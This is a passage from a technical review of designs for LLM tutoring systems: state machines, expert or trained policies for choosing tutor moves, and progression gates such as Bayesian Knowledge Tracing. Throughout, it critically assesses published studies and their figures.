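| MWPTutor, stored replies, MetaMath-13B | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt only | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.82 |

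The paper's first version covered only stored replies, so its best score is 0.90. A later version added the live tutor and its perfect result.

The MetaMath row is the most informative about the state machine itself. Inside the wrapper, this much weaker model got more learners to the right answer than GPT-4 did alone, but it gave the answer away in a third of conversations. The structure kept the lesson moving towards the answer but could not make up for poor hints.

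On 180 easier problems, mostly of one to three steps, GPT-4 alone succeeded 98% of the time and both stored versions 100%. The state machine made little difference on these problems because GPT-4 rarely failed without it. With current models, it would probably make little difference on the harder problems too.

The transitions also went wrong in some conversations. People who worked in education judged 102 hints from the stored version and found almost a third redundant, because the learner had just said what the hint asked about. In one problem, the learner correctly proposed multiplying the number of books sold in the second year by their price, $20. The code required both 65 and 20, and the learner had not typed 65, so the tutor asked how much money the books had earned that year. Using live replies barely changed the number of hints that judges considered non-redundant.

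The opposite error, accepting a wrong answer, was worse. In a problem about chicken feed, the stored version checked for the correct answer, 60. The learner calculated 60 cups for one meal, multiplied by three meals and wrongly answered 180 cups for the day. Because the code found 60 in the learner's working, the tutor replied "60 is correct, well done," accepting the wrong answer and revealing the right one. The live version accepted an answer only if both the code and GPT-4 marked it correct, which may be why it rejected some correct answers.

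In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the live version with human tutors on 210 problems, again with simulated learners. Thirty-five people with teaching experience read the first five turns of each pair of conversations without knowing who the tutors were. On average, they rated MWPTutor higher for conciseness, empathy and support for the learner's own work. It also scored slightly higher on engagement, but that difference could be due to chance.

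The engagement ratings depended heavily on MWPTutor's starting state. If part of the learner's solution matched a stored path, MWPTutor continued from there. Otherwise, it started the problem again. On a scale from −5 (all five judges preferred the human) to 5 (all five preferred MWPTutor), it averaged 1.42 when it continued and −0.84 when it started again. The judges couldn't see the learner's earlier solution, so starting again may have looked ruder than it was. Still, a lesson needs more than one starting point if learners can arrive with work already done.

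### Stages that fit many lessons

MWPTutor needs a new graph for every problem. A developer can avoid this by making the states phases of a lesson, as in Ace, a voice tutor built by two Microsoft developers. *Don't Let the LLM Drive* (Bahidika and Allou, 2026) lists Ace's states as intro, teach, check, grade, advance and wrap. In each state, the model gets a single task and returns the result. Code validates the result and moves the lesson to the next state, which the model cannot specify. Code also decides whether the learner was right and whether the lesson is over.

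Ace's state machine covers practical steps that are easy to forget, such as drawing on a whiteboard and clearing the queue of pending actions. Bahidika and Allou add to it when new situations come up. They report that the wrapper let them use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, instead of the much larger Opus 4.7, but they give no measurements. They also don't explain how Ace grades an answer. Grading is the hard part of any design whose states work for every subject, because a state called "check" doesn't contain a specific value like the 450 in the coats table.

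In *A Constraint-Driven Conversational Architecture for Staged Task Interaction Using Large Language Models*, Ilagan and Ilagan (2026) suggest writing down more about each stage: the work the learner must produce, what the tutor may do, what it must withhold and the conditions for leaving. Their example is a lesson on interviewing potential customers for a new business. A learner asks for interview questions while still at the stage of describing the problem. The code detects that the description lacks a type of customer, a situation and a difficulty, so it keeps the lesson at that stage and has the model ask about those.

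They have not tested the design. They call their code "deterministic", but some of the design's conditions are harder to check than that word implies. For example, the second stage ends when the learner's hypothesis is "falsifiable and linked to problem", which only a model could judge from free text.

Stages defined by educators have had a trial with real students. Riazi and Rooshenas (2027), in *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design*, built a tutor for drawing entity-relationship diagrams, which show the kinds of things a database will store and how they are connected. When a student asks for feedback on one connection, GPT-4o compares it with the assignment and writes a diagnosis that the student doesn't see. The student then goes through up to four stages:

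| Stage | What the student gets |
|---|---|
| Concept check | Up to three questions written by educators, with no mention of the error |
| Guided application | A question about the student's own diagram, built from an educator's template |
| Guided feedback | A hint at the general problem, without the correction |
| Guided Q&A | A conversation that may name the faulty part and recommend a change |

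MWPTutor gives more help after a wrong answer, but here the student decides after every stage whether to return to the diagram or ask for more explicit help. The editor is always one click away, so students can't get stuck in a stage. Educators can reuse the questions and stages in any assignment with the same learning objective, and they can skip, repeat or replace a stage without rebuilding the diagnosis.

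Forty-eight students completed the homework and made 383 requests for feedback, which was optional. The tutor diagnosed an error in 250 of these requests. Only 12 of those 250 reached the fourth stage, and 35 ended when the first questions appeared, before the student had answered any. In a voluntary survey, none of the 28 students who answered the question thought the tutor revealed too much too early, while 11 of 28 found it too indirect when they needed an answer. A shortcut to more explicit help might have suited those 11 students better than having to go through the stages in order.

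### Saving the lesson and picking it up again

If the learner's place in the lesson is recorded only in the conversation, it can be lost when the learner closes their laptop or when the conversation grows longer than the model can take in.

*Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a course in which the programming assistant Claude Code teaches people to use Claude Code. Early testers lost their progress while setting up the course, so the setup became a state machine that writes each state to a file, which lets it survive interruptions and crashes. When a learner returns, the program asks about their project and experience before it looks for saved progress, so it can check the old record against their current choices.

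The wrapper does less within the lessons. The model itself updates a note such as "Current Step: 7.3" and is instructed to look for skipped steps before starting a new module. The pauses between steps also depend on the prompt. Naboulsi gives no count but reports that the model usually follows these instructions.

The course also has to handle lesson changes while learners are partway through. When Claude Code gains a feature, an automatic update adds new teaching steps only just before a module's final checkpoint and never renumbers the old ones, so a saved "7.3" still refers to the same step. A developer who needs to reorder steps can save the graph version alongside each learner's position and let anyone who has started finish on the old version.

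In a pilot with 27 software engineers, average self-rated skill rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5. The pilot had no comparison group and did not test the effect of saving progress.

Some information is better worked out again than restored. Riazi and Rooshenas keep the history of a request while the student moves through the stages. Once the student goes back to the editor, they discard the diagnosis and start the next request with a new one, because the diagram may have changed. What the learner has already shown is safer to keep. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) describes a record, for each learner and type of problem, of the steps the learner has demonstrated by entering a correct value. For Dana, the wrapper would save the fact that she converted 1/3 to 4/12 on Tuesday, but not a guess about why she got 1/4 wrong.

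### Missing states and missing solutions

The most common gap is a missing transition for messages that are neither "right" nor "wrong". A learner may ask what "profit" means, answer a later step or solve several steps at once. If a learner opens the coats problem with "40 and 50, so 90", MWPTutor's matching rule credits only one step, and the tutor then asks for the next. Checking each message against all the remaining steps, including the last, fixes this.

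Transitions can be missing too. Ilagan and Ilagan's diagram has arrows only from each stage to the next. A learner whose interviews disprove the hypothesis has no route back to rewrite it, even though the interviews are meant to test it. Ace's published sequence also shows no path from "grade" back to "teach" after a wrong answer, so a developer copying it would need to add one.

A graph can also omit a valid solution. Mikhael paid $450 for the coats and sells them for $240 and $300, so a learner can add the two prices to get $540, then subtract $450 to get $90. Neither branch contains this method, so the code finds no match for a learner who correctly begins with 240. The live version's prompt makes this worse, because its instruction for learners who take the problem in another direction is "let them know that it is not what we want".

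Dana could run into the same problem. The gate in her lesson opens when she types 4/12 and 3/12, so it would stay shut if she used 24 as the common denominator and typed 8/24 and 6/24. The developer can fix this by defining the step as a condition to meet instead of a particular answer, so that the gate accepts any two fractions that equal 1/3 and 1/4 and have the same denominator.

Adding more solutions to the graph also helps. MWPTutor gets several from GPT-4, while *Leaks by Installments* builds its graph from one reference solution, which would leave out one of the two branches for the coats. *MUSE* (2026), which tests whether programming tutors support a student's own valid solution or steer towards another, cites research finding that working with several methods can improve understanding. It also notes that explanations work best when the learner is ready for them. A lesson could therefore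 include an optional state after the answer in which the tutor shows the other branch.

### False steps and wrong diagnoses

A generated solution can have correct arithmetic and still contain steps that don't make sense. In one of MWPTutor's problems, Candice starts with 80 sticky notes, buys a packet, uses 220 notes and has 23 left. One stored step subtracts 23 from 80 and describes the result, 57, as the number of notes she used, although she used 220. Subtracting 57 from 220 then gives 163, the correct size of the packet. A path through this step therefore passes a check on both the arithmetic and the final answer, but a tutor following it would teach the learner something false.

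People make such errors too. The list of causes for the history question names the Triple Alliance's rival as the "Central Power Alliance", but it was the Triple Entente. If the wrapper used those words as key terms, it would reject a correct answer. Naboulsi's course has automatic tests that check all 50 lesson files for missing modules and wrong numbering, but tests of that kind would not detect a false statement.

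A false prerequisite is harder to see, because each topic looks reasonable on its own. In Tio and colleagues' system, a language model draws up the graph of topics when the learner first asks a question, and the graph stays fixed for the session. The learner has to master every topic in it to finish. In their example, someone who wants to understand tariffs and sanctions may have to study diplomacy first, and international relations before that. If one of those links is wrong, a business owner who knows tariffs well could spend much of the 100-turn session on material she doesn't need. Letting the learner try a later topic, and dropping the prerequisite if she succeeds, would limit the damage.

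A tutor that misdiagnoses a learner's mistake can go wrong even when the graph is sound. Many recent tutors classify the mistake, choose a strategy for it and then write a reply. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) points out that early errors in such a sequence tend to carry through to later steps. Every stage can work as designed and still push the learner towards the wrong correction, more explicitly each time.

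In one example Riazi and Rooshenas found in their students' work, the tutor confused two properties of a connection in a diagram. The first is whether everything of one kind must take part in the connection, as when every employee must belong to a department. The second is whether something can be identified only through the connection, which isn't true of an employee with a staff number. The tutor took the first property as proof of the second, and the student changed the diagram accordingly. When the student asked for feedback again, the tutor examined the new diagram and diagnosed it correctly, and the student fixed the connection. If a wrapper had saved the first diagnosis, the tutor would not have had this chance to correct it.

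Vague early stages sometimes protected students from a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the diagnosis only determined the topic of the first questions, and the student read an accurate explanation written by an educator and never made the mistaken change. In other cases, students saw the false claim and acted on it. Students changed the relevant part of the diagram after 128 of the 250 diagnosed errors, and 91 of those changes at least partly matched the hidden diagnosis. Because matches with wrong diagnoses also counted, the study can't show how often the advice was good.

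The stages did not help when the tutor missed an error. If the tutor found no errors, as in 133 of the 383 requests, the student went straight to the third stage, where the tutor confirmed that the work was fine. Riazi and Rooshenas did not measure how many of those confirmations were wrong. Sending these students through the concept check first would give them a chance to find an error the model had missed.

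## Choosing the tutor's next move

A graph of solution steps shows what the learner still has to do, but it doesn't determine how the tutor should respond. When Dana types "4/12 and 4/12? pls just tell me", the lesson stays on converting 1/4. The tutor could ask her to check her work, point her to the second fraction, explain how to convert it or tell her 3/12.

Code can look up the tutor's next move in a set of fixed rules. The language model can choose the move itself, either while it writes the reply or in a separate call beforehand. Or the wrapper can use a trained policy, a separate program that has learned which choices lead to progress by training on many practice lessons, usually simulated.

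In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found an explicit method for choosing the tutor's next move in 62 of 88 studies. Only 9 of the 88 also based the choice on an estimate of what the learner knew and measured an outcome for the learner or the task. Much of the research therefore shows whether a tutor makes the intended moves without showing whether they help anyone learn.

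### A graph of teaching intentions

StratL, a wrapper around GPT-4o, leaves the choice of the tutor's next move to teaching experts. Puech, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, describe it as a graph like MWPTutor's, except that each node is an intention, such as "give a hint" or "ask for the next step", instead of a step in a solution. One graph can therefore be used for many problems.

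The experts drew the graph for productive failure, a method in which students attempt an open problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. The tutor's job is to get them to try several approaches, even flawed ones. In one problem, students who haven't yet learned about variance see how many goals three footballers scored in each of five years and have to invent ways to measure who was most consistent.

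StratL handles each student message in three steps:

1. **Classify the message.** GPT-4o reads the problem, its solution and the conversation, then picks every label that applies from a list of 13. Eleven describe the student's work or requests, such as "made a numerical error". The other two are a strong lack of motivation and a strong lack of self-confidence.
2. **Follow the graph.** Code starts from the intentions behind the tutor's last message and follows every arrow whose condition the labels meet. Several arrows can apply at once, so the tutor can have more than one intention.
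3. **Assemble the prompt.** Each intention has a stock instruction. Code adds the relevant ones to the tutor's standing prompt, and GPT-4o writes the reply.

In symbols, where H is the conversation so far and K is the problem with its solution:

sₙ = ψ(Hₙ, K)

iₙ₊₁ = φ(iₙ, sₙ)

yₙ₊₁ ~ p(y | iₙ₊₁, Hₙ, K)

The classifier ψ produces the labels s. The graph φ, the only part that is fixed code, turns them into the next intentions i, and the model writes the reply y.

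The first time a student makes a mistake, the graph selects "guide self-correction", and the tutor asks the student to find the mistake. If the mistake persists, the tutor gives a strong hint. When a student asks how to solve the problem, the tutor asks for a guess or an intuition, but it gives a hint to a student who shows little confidence. If a student's complete solution differs from the standard one, the tutor asks about its limits. If the student gives the standard solution, the tutor moves to a review and says goodbye.

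Dana's message could receive two labels, one for the wrong fraction and one for asking how to do it. GPT-4o's reply would then have to both ask her to find her own mistake and invite her to guess. The graph also uses only the last set of intentions and doesn't count failed tries, so a rule such as "give the answer after the third try" would need a separate counter.

### Expert rules against the model's own choice

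Puech and colleagues compared StratL with three simpler versions, using GPT-4 to play the student. The second problem asked for a fair way to share 250 parliamentary seats among six states. The score, out of 4, counts the key ideas the student reached without the tutor revealing or directly hinting at them.

| How the tutor got its intention | Approaches tried, footballers | Score, footballers | Score, seats |
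|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' graph (StratL) | 2.34 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| No stated intention | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Always "ask for the next step" | 1.34 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o chose from the same list | 1.34 | 3.67 | 3.11 |

Each figure is an average of only three conversations. StratL's 2.34 comes from seven approaches in total, against four when GPT-4o chose, and a difference of three could easily be luck. The score also rewards a tutor for never helping. A tutor that always asked "what next?" scored at least as well as StratL, probably because the simulated student needed little help. Puech and colleagues recognise this and put more weight on the number of approaches.

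The fourth version also isn't quite a direct comparison between the experts and the model, because GPT-4o received the labels, the list of intentions and a short description of productive failure, but not the experts' rules about which intention should follow which label. A current model given those rules in its prompt might follow them well.

The researchers then tried StratL and the version with no stated intention on 17 ninth-grade pupils in Singapore. Each pupil worked on one problem for 15 minutes. On the footballers problem, pupils using StratL came up with 2.6 approaches on average, while those using the other version came up with no more than one. The difference was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the two groups had only nine pupils in total.

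Those nine also rated StratL as less helpful, at 1.20 out of 3 against 2.00. Pupils may dislike a tutor that holds back, but the groups are too small to tell. The trial didn't measure learning or include the version in which GPT-4o chose its own intentions. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is far behind current models, but the three-step design works with any model.

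### Rules in order of priority

In a graph, a developer has to draw an arrow for every situation. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (Kadir, 2026) instead describes a system, ES-LLMs, in which several sets of rules propose moves and the system ranks the proposals. The name stands for "Ensemble of Specialized LLMs", which is misleading because the specialists that choose the moves are ordinary code, and a language model only puts the chosen move into words.

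Safety rules take priority, followed by rules for assessment, feedback, hints and encouragement. Suppose a student asks for a hint before trying the problem. The hint rules may call for a full hint, but the safety rules call for "deny hint", so the tutor denies it. Another rule calls for the next problem once the estimated chance that the student has mastered the skill passes 0.95 (see "Deciding when the learner may move on" for more on such estimates).

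The code sends the remaining actions to GPT-4o mini, a small model, with an instruction to combine them into one reply without changing them. If the model is unavailable, the code uses fixed sentences instead.

Kadir compared this with a single prompt to the same model, in 2,400 runs with simulated students:

| Measure | Single prompt | ES-LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the teaching rules | 62.4% | 100% |
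| Hints per dialogue | 6.8 | 0.44 |
| Gain in estimated mastery | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gain per hint, as reported | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,300 | 590 |

The 100% follows from the design, because the code that picks the action includes the rule that a student must try before getting a hint. Any lower figure would have meant a bug. The 100% also doesn't guarantee that the tutor's wording follows the rule. A model that has to deny Dana a hint could still write, "Have a go first, but remember that 12 ÷ 4 is 3." The 62.4% is more informative, although Kadir doesn't say whether the single prompt stated the rule.

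The simulated students gained more from the single prompt. Kadir calls this the "Mastery Gain Paradox" and argues that too much help inflated their short-term performance. Real students can do well with a chatbot and badly without it, but the simulation didn't test students later without the tutor, so we can't tell whether that happened here. Kadir also presents the higher gain per hint as an advantage of ES-LLMs, but gain per hint isn't a sign of learning if the gain itself isn't.

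The arithmetic has problems too. Kadir writes that the single prompt gave "12x more hints", but 6.8 divided by 0.44 is about 15. Dividing the mastery gain by the number of hints gives the reported 0.10 for the single prompt, but gives 0.91 for ES-LLMs, not the reported 0.33. Averaging a separate ratio for each dialogue could explain the difference. But with an average of 0.44 hints, more than half of the ES-LLMs dialogues must have had none, and the gain per hint is undefined for those.

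The best evidence for ES-LLMs comes from six educators and education researchers, who each read 24 pairs of dialogues without knowing which tutor was which. They preferred ES-LLMs in 132 of the 144 comparisons and the single-prompt tutor in 10, with 2 ties. Several praised ES-LLMs for withholding answers from students who kept typing "idk". They liked it less on trivial sums such as 1 + 1, where it gave unnecessary help.

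These readers saw the tutor's words, which the adherence figure doesn't measure. But they judged how good the tutoring looked, and the 144 comparisons covered only 24 pairs. A stronger model or a more careful prompt would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Training a policy to choose

Fixed rules depend on someone knowing which move is best, whereas a trained policy can learn this by trial and error if it has something to practise on.

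Tio and colleagues trained the small program that chooses topics in their system with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that gradually makes rewarded choices more likely. No language model took part in the training. The simulated learner was a formula. After n exchanges on a topic, the chance of a good answer was

P = min(n/k, 1)

if the learner had mastered every prerequisite, and zero otherwise. The number k, which varied by topic and learner, set how much practice the topic needed, and the program never saw it. It saw the graph of topics and a few running counts for each one, such as the number of good answers and the current run of bad ones. It earned 10 points when the learner mastered the final topic and lost a fraction of a point on every other turn. It practised for 50 million turns on 80 subjects.

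The table shows how often learners mastered every topic within 100 turns, on ten subjects that the program had not practised.

| What chose the next topic | Information about the learner | Full mastery |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 28.3% |
| Fixed order, moving on after three good answers in a row | Exact result of each answer | 41.7% |
| Trained policy | Exact result of each answer | 93.3% |
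| Trained policy | A small language model's judgement of each reply | 78–82% |
| GPT-5 mini | The learner's replies | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The learner's replies | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash | The true amount of practice needed | 100% |

The last row helps explain the others, because it shows that both language models could put topics in a sensible order when they knew how much practice the learner needed. They were bad at working this out from the conversation. Late in a session, Gemini increasingly jumped to the final topic or gave an answer that the system couldn't use. Tio and colleagues link this to the growing transcript, whereas the trained program worked from a fixed set of counts. Giving the language models the same counts would have shown how much of the program's lead came from training and how much from the counts. The test learners also followed the same formula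 as the learners the program had practised on.

DICE applies the idea to moves within a problem. Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, trained a policy to choose among six: accept the answer and go on, help with arithmetic, hint at a concept, answer a question, ask for a justification, or return to the current step. They were mainly interested in whether the tutor should step in at all, so they measured the value of each intervention as

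IV(x, a) = μ(x, a) − μ(x, a₀)

Here μ is the average progress that a simulated student makes after move a in situation x, and a₀ is the move of accepting the answer and continuing. A language model scored the student's next message as 1, 0.5 or 0. By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in the training examples did no good or did harm. The policy learned more from the useful interventions and nothing from the rest. In one version, the policy also intervened only if it rated an intervention at least 1.28 times as likely as accepting the answer to be the right move.

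In the main test, a small model played a student who had 20 turns to solve three problems of increasing difficulty. The student solved all three in 56% of sessions with this version of DICE, 44% with a tutor modelled on StratL and 22% with a prompt-only tutor. The tutor modelled on StratL kept questioning students who were already right; its over-intervention rate was 0.77, compared with 0.03 for DICE.

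DICE never accepted a wrong final answer, while the imitation of StratL accepted them at a rate of 0.27. DICE's result also follows from its design, because code compares the student's final answer with the stored one and blocks acceptance if they differ. Without the model that verifies answers before DICE accepts them, the rate was 0.29. Training had taught the policy when to stop asking questions, but not how to spot a wrong answer. A developer could add the same checks to a tutor with fixed rules.

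Developers can also train the tutor model itself. Macina and colleagues trained tutors that moved from explaining to drawing ideas out of the student, although the reward didn't specify any such move. After training, a prompt describing good tutoring barely changed the tutors' moves, though it greatly changed the untrained model's. A teacher might therefore find it hard to switch such a tutor to another style. Tio and colleagues also tried training a tutor model directly but gave up because it opened almost every reply with the same praise.

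Evidence from real students suggests that an algorithm can choose problems well. Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analysed the results of 770 students (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). All the students had the same chatbot. A random half received a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm picked the difficulty of each problem for the others. The students with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI.

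The algorithm estimated each student's progress, partly by using a language model to analyze their code and chats, then planned several problems ahead. Chung and colleagues set it up with data from an earlier pilot course. The trial is much better evidence than any simulation, but it applies only to choosing the next problem, not to choosing a hint halfway through one.

### When the wrapper misreads the learner

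The tutor has to interpret the learner's message before choosing its next move, whatever method it uses to choose. StratL does this with a classifier. About 82% of the labels it gave were right (precision), and it gave 75% of the labels it should have (recall), for an F1 score of 0.77. One researcher supplied the correct labels. The sample was small, and the paper describes it inconsistently, as ten conversations in one place and as two conversations for each problem in another.

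The classifier did worse when it didn't have to justify its labels (0.70) and when it saw only the most recent exchanges (0.68).

One pupil in Singapore complained that the tutor "keeps on asking me to check my answer although it was correct". Puech and colleagues trace this to labelling errors. If the classifier marks a correct answer as a mistake, the graph has the tutor ask the pupil to find the mistake. The pupil finds none and repeats the answer, the classifier makes the same error, and the graph then has the tutor give a strong hint about a mistake that doesn't exist.

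A prompt-only tutor can also misjudge a pupil. One pupil who used the version with no stated intention complained that it ignored ideas other than the "key points that it wants". But with a graph, a developer can find the wrong label in the log and see which arrow it triggered, whereas a model that reads the message and chooses the move in one step produces no separate label to inspect.

One way to choose the next move is to have fixed code read the clear messages and leave only the unclear ones to a model. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, tested this in a French-language university course on designing databases for business decisions. Their assistant answers questions instead of leading a lesson, so its moves are kinds of answer: a definition, an explanation, an illustration, a comparison, or the name of a concept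 that the student has described.

The code gives each kind of answer points for matching words and phrasings in the student's question, such as 3 for an action verb and 5 for a sentence pattern. It also looks for any of the course's 43 concepts. If exactly one kind of answer reaches 3 points, the code chooses it. Otherwise, a language model decides. The code then collects the passages the teacher assigned to that kind of answer, and the model turns them into a reply. For example, a student who asks what a natural key is gets its definition, the definition of the broader term "key", and a note on how it differs from a business key.

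The rules produced no decision for 133 (68%) of 195 real questions from 24 students. This was correct for 37 of the 133, which were social messages or outside the course. When the rules did produce a decision, 73% of the combinations of answer type and concept were right, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older small model that attempted nearly all the questions.

Despite the figures above, using the rules first and Gemini for the rest did worse than using Gemini alone, with an F1 of 63.5 out of 100 against 67.8. The rules decided only on clearly worded questions, where Gemini probably did much better than its overall 60%. The combination did save about a third of the calls to Gemini. Before putting rules in front of a model, a developer should compare the two on the messages the rules would handle.

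The rules had also looked better on questions that the teacher wrote for testing, where they recognised the kind of question about as well as Gemini did, scoring 65.6 to Gemini's 60.2. On real questions, the rules scored 62.5 and Gemini scored 80.6. Students mostly wanted explanations, and the rules recognised only 9% of those requests because few students used the expected phrasing. Brisson and colleagues still consider it safer for the rules to return nothing than to guess wrongly, since the assistant can then ask the student to rephrase, while a wrong guess produces a fluent answer to a different question.

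A trained policy also performs worse when replies are misjudged. When a language model judged the replies in Tio and colleagues' test, the policy's success rate fell from 93.3% to between 78% and 82%, and the average session grew from about 53 turns to between 64 and 68. The policy bases its choice on several answers, so one mistake matters less than it does in a graph. But it was trained only on the true result of each answer, never on a judge's mistakes. The real drop in performance could be larger than the one measured, because the judge's verdict also updated the simulated learner, and a wrongly accepted answer may have counted as progress.

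### Where each method fits

Fixed rules work best when a teacher can say in advance what should happen and code can recognise the situation. For example, a rule can depend on whether Dana has tried the conversion and how many times. For a message such as "wait so the bottom is like the size of the slice", the language model is better placed to choose among the moves the rules still allow.

Training a policy requires a decision that comes up thousands of times and has a result the developer can measure. Choosing the next problem on a large platform meets both conditions. A teacher with one course and thirty students could write ten rules in far less time than it would take to collect enough training data.

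Any of these tutors can also limit the damage from misreading a student by choosing a move that makes sense under more than one interpretation. When DICE can't confirm that an answer is correct, it asks the student to justify it, which is reasonable whether the answer is right or wrong. If Dana types "is the 2nd one 3?", she may mean 3/12 or the number she multiplies by, so the tutor can ask, "Three what?"

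## Deciding when the learner may move on

A progression gate needs better evidence of what the learner understands than the choice of a hint does. If the tutor misreads the learner and asks a clumsy question, it loses one turn, but if it moves on, it may never come back to the step the learner missed.

The simplest gate lets the tutor model decide. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents*, tried this with tutors that guide a student through writing a Python function for an existing program. In preliminary experiments, the tutors were overconfident and ended sessions too early because most of them overlooked gaps in the student's prior knowledge. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Its main experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models probably end sessions too early less often.

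The researchers used a second model, Mixtral-8x7B, to make this decision, and called it a dialogue manager. Its input was the conversation and everything the tutor and the student had been told. The session ended when the manager judged that the student had reached the goal, or after eight turns. A developer can copy only part of this, because the students were simulated and the manager could look up the knowledge each one was given. No such record exists for a real learner like Dana.

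After each session, the student wrote the function without the tutor, and it was tested automatically. With GPT-4o as a tutor with plain instructions, the pass rate rose from 21.2% before tutoring to 38.7% after. Some sessions may have reached the eight-turn limit, but the end of a conversation is still weak evidence that the student can write the function alone.

### Four kinds of evidence

A gate fails when it lets a learner advance who has not met its condition (a false pass) or holds back a learner who has (a false block).

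| Evidence | Example from Dana's lesson | False pass | False block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed test | Code checks that her answer equals 7/10 | She copied the answer | She types "7 over 10", which the code cannot read |
| Matching text | Her message contains "same" and "denominator" | "do they need the same denominator??" | "the bottoms have to match" |
| Model's judgement | A model reads her explanation and marks it right or wrong | It accepts a fluent explanation that is wrong | It rejects a clumsy one that is right |
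| Mastery estimate | Her record of right and wrong answers gives a probability above 0.95 | Lucky guesses raise the estimate | A typo lowers it |

### Passed tests

Pisan argues that a language model should never decide whether a student's code is correct. The system should compile, run and test the code, and the model should only put the result into words. Comparing Dana's fraction with 7/10 is the same kind of check.

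A test can still pass bad work if it has the wrong cases. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, published the tests for three short Python tasks. One task is a bus-fare calculator in which children under 13 pay less and travel before 9am costs extra. The tests use passengers aged 10 and 30, at 8:00 and 12:00, so a program that charges a 13-year-old the child's fare would pass, as would one that charges the wrong fare at 9:00. Another task asks whether a pizza order is within budget, but the tests check only the number of slices, the number of pizzas and the cost. A program that gives the wrong answer about the budget would still pass.

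The same tests could also block correct work. One looks for "288.00" in the output and, if taken literally, would fail a program that prints 288.

Passing a test also doesn't show who did the work. In that study, an unrestricted assistant wrote the complete program in 59.5% of sessions, and every session in the analysis ended with a program that passed. A gate based on a test therefore also needs a record of who wrote what, or a new problem that the learner solves alone, such as Dana's second sum.

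### Matching text and a model's judgement

When the learner has to explain something, code can look for patterns that the developer wrote in advance. Hou and colleagues' tutor, CoMeT, counts a decision as settled only when every pattern for it matches something in the learner's messages or work. Requiring every match makes false passes rarer and false blocks more common, though the paper doesn't report how often either happens. MWPTutor's chicken-feed mistake was a false pass of this kind. Rules that miss students' phrasing, as those of Brisson and colleagues did, would cause false blocks.

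A language model copes better with unexpected wording, but it also sometimes moves learners on too early and sometimes holds them back too long. Pal and colleagues measured these errors with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the tutor and a smaller one as the student. The table gives results for single problems. SocraticLM is a tutor model trained on question-led dialogues, and MathDial is a collection of mathematics tutoring dialogues.

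| Tutor | Rate of accepting wrong replies | Rate of interrupting a student who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MathDial | 0.133 | 0.673 |
| Prompted to ask Socratic questions | 0.391 | 0.486 |
| SocraticLM | 0.546 | 0.190 |
| DICE, most cautious about intervening | 0.335 | 0.002 |

The tutor that accepted the fewest wrong replies also interrupted correct students most often. In sessions with three problems, its students solved all three only 8% of the time. DICE rarely interrupted correct students but accepted about a third of wrong replies. Its perfect record on final answers, described earlier, depended on separate checks.

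A false block can waste a learner's time and also lead them to abandon a correct answer. In one conversation with SocraticLM, a human student correctly answered that a printing bill came to $270 including tax. The tutor replied that the student seemed to have left out the tax. The student changed the answer to $250, which was wrong, and needed three more messages to get the tutor to accept $270.

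Pal and colleagues trace such errors to training examples labeled by people or models who could see the correct answer. The tutor learned to respond as confidently as they did, even though it lacked the answer that justified their confidence. A developer can avoid some of these errors by giving the correct answer to a separate judging model that never writes to the learner.

Asking the judge about one point at a time also makes its verdict easier to inspect. In Wang and colleagues' system, the tutor model marks each piece of required knowledge as unknown unless the dialogue contains evidence that the learner knows it. Removing this step lowered the pass rate from 43.7% to 41.7% with GPT-4o and from 39.3% to 35.8% with Llama-3.1-70B. Both differences could be due to chance, but "unknown" is still a good default for a gate, because Dana's silence about denominators should not count in her favor.

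### Estimating mastery from several answers

One right answer may be luck and one wrong answer may be a typo. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) allows for both by turning a series of answers into a probability that the learner knows a skill. It treats the skill as either known or not known, and needs four numbers:

- the prior, P(L), which is the chance that the learner knows the skill before answering
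- the slip rate, S, which is the chance that a learner who knows it answers wrongly
- the guess rate, G, which is the chance that a learner who doesn't know it answers correctly
- the learning rate, T, which is the chance that a learner who doesn't know it learns it between one answer and the next

Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, which presents a free Python library for the method, give the update. After a right answer:

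P(L | right) = P(L)(1 − S) / [P(L)(1 − S) + (1 − P(L))G]

After a wrong one:

P(L | wrong) = P(L)S / [P(L)S + (1 − P(L))(1 − G)]

In either case, the code then allows for learning:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer))T

Suppose Dana has a prior of 0.70 for converting fractions, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gate opens at 0.95. Her first answer is right:

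0.70 × 0.9 / (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.913

0.913 + 0.087 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

After one right answer, the gate stays shut. A second right answer raises the estimate to about 0.98 and opens the gate. If the learner's second answer is wrong instead, the estimate falls to about 0.64, and she needs two more right answers. If her first answer is wrong, she needs three.

The same numbers give the two error rates. A learner who knows the skill has a 19% chance of slipping at least once in two answers (1 − 0.9²) and having to do extra exercises. A learner who doesn't know it, and learns nothing in between, has a 4% chance of guessing both answers correctly (0.2²).

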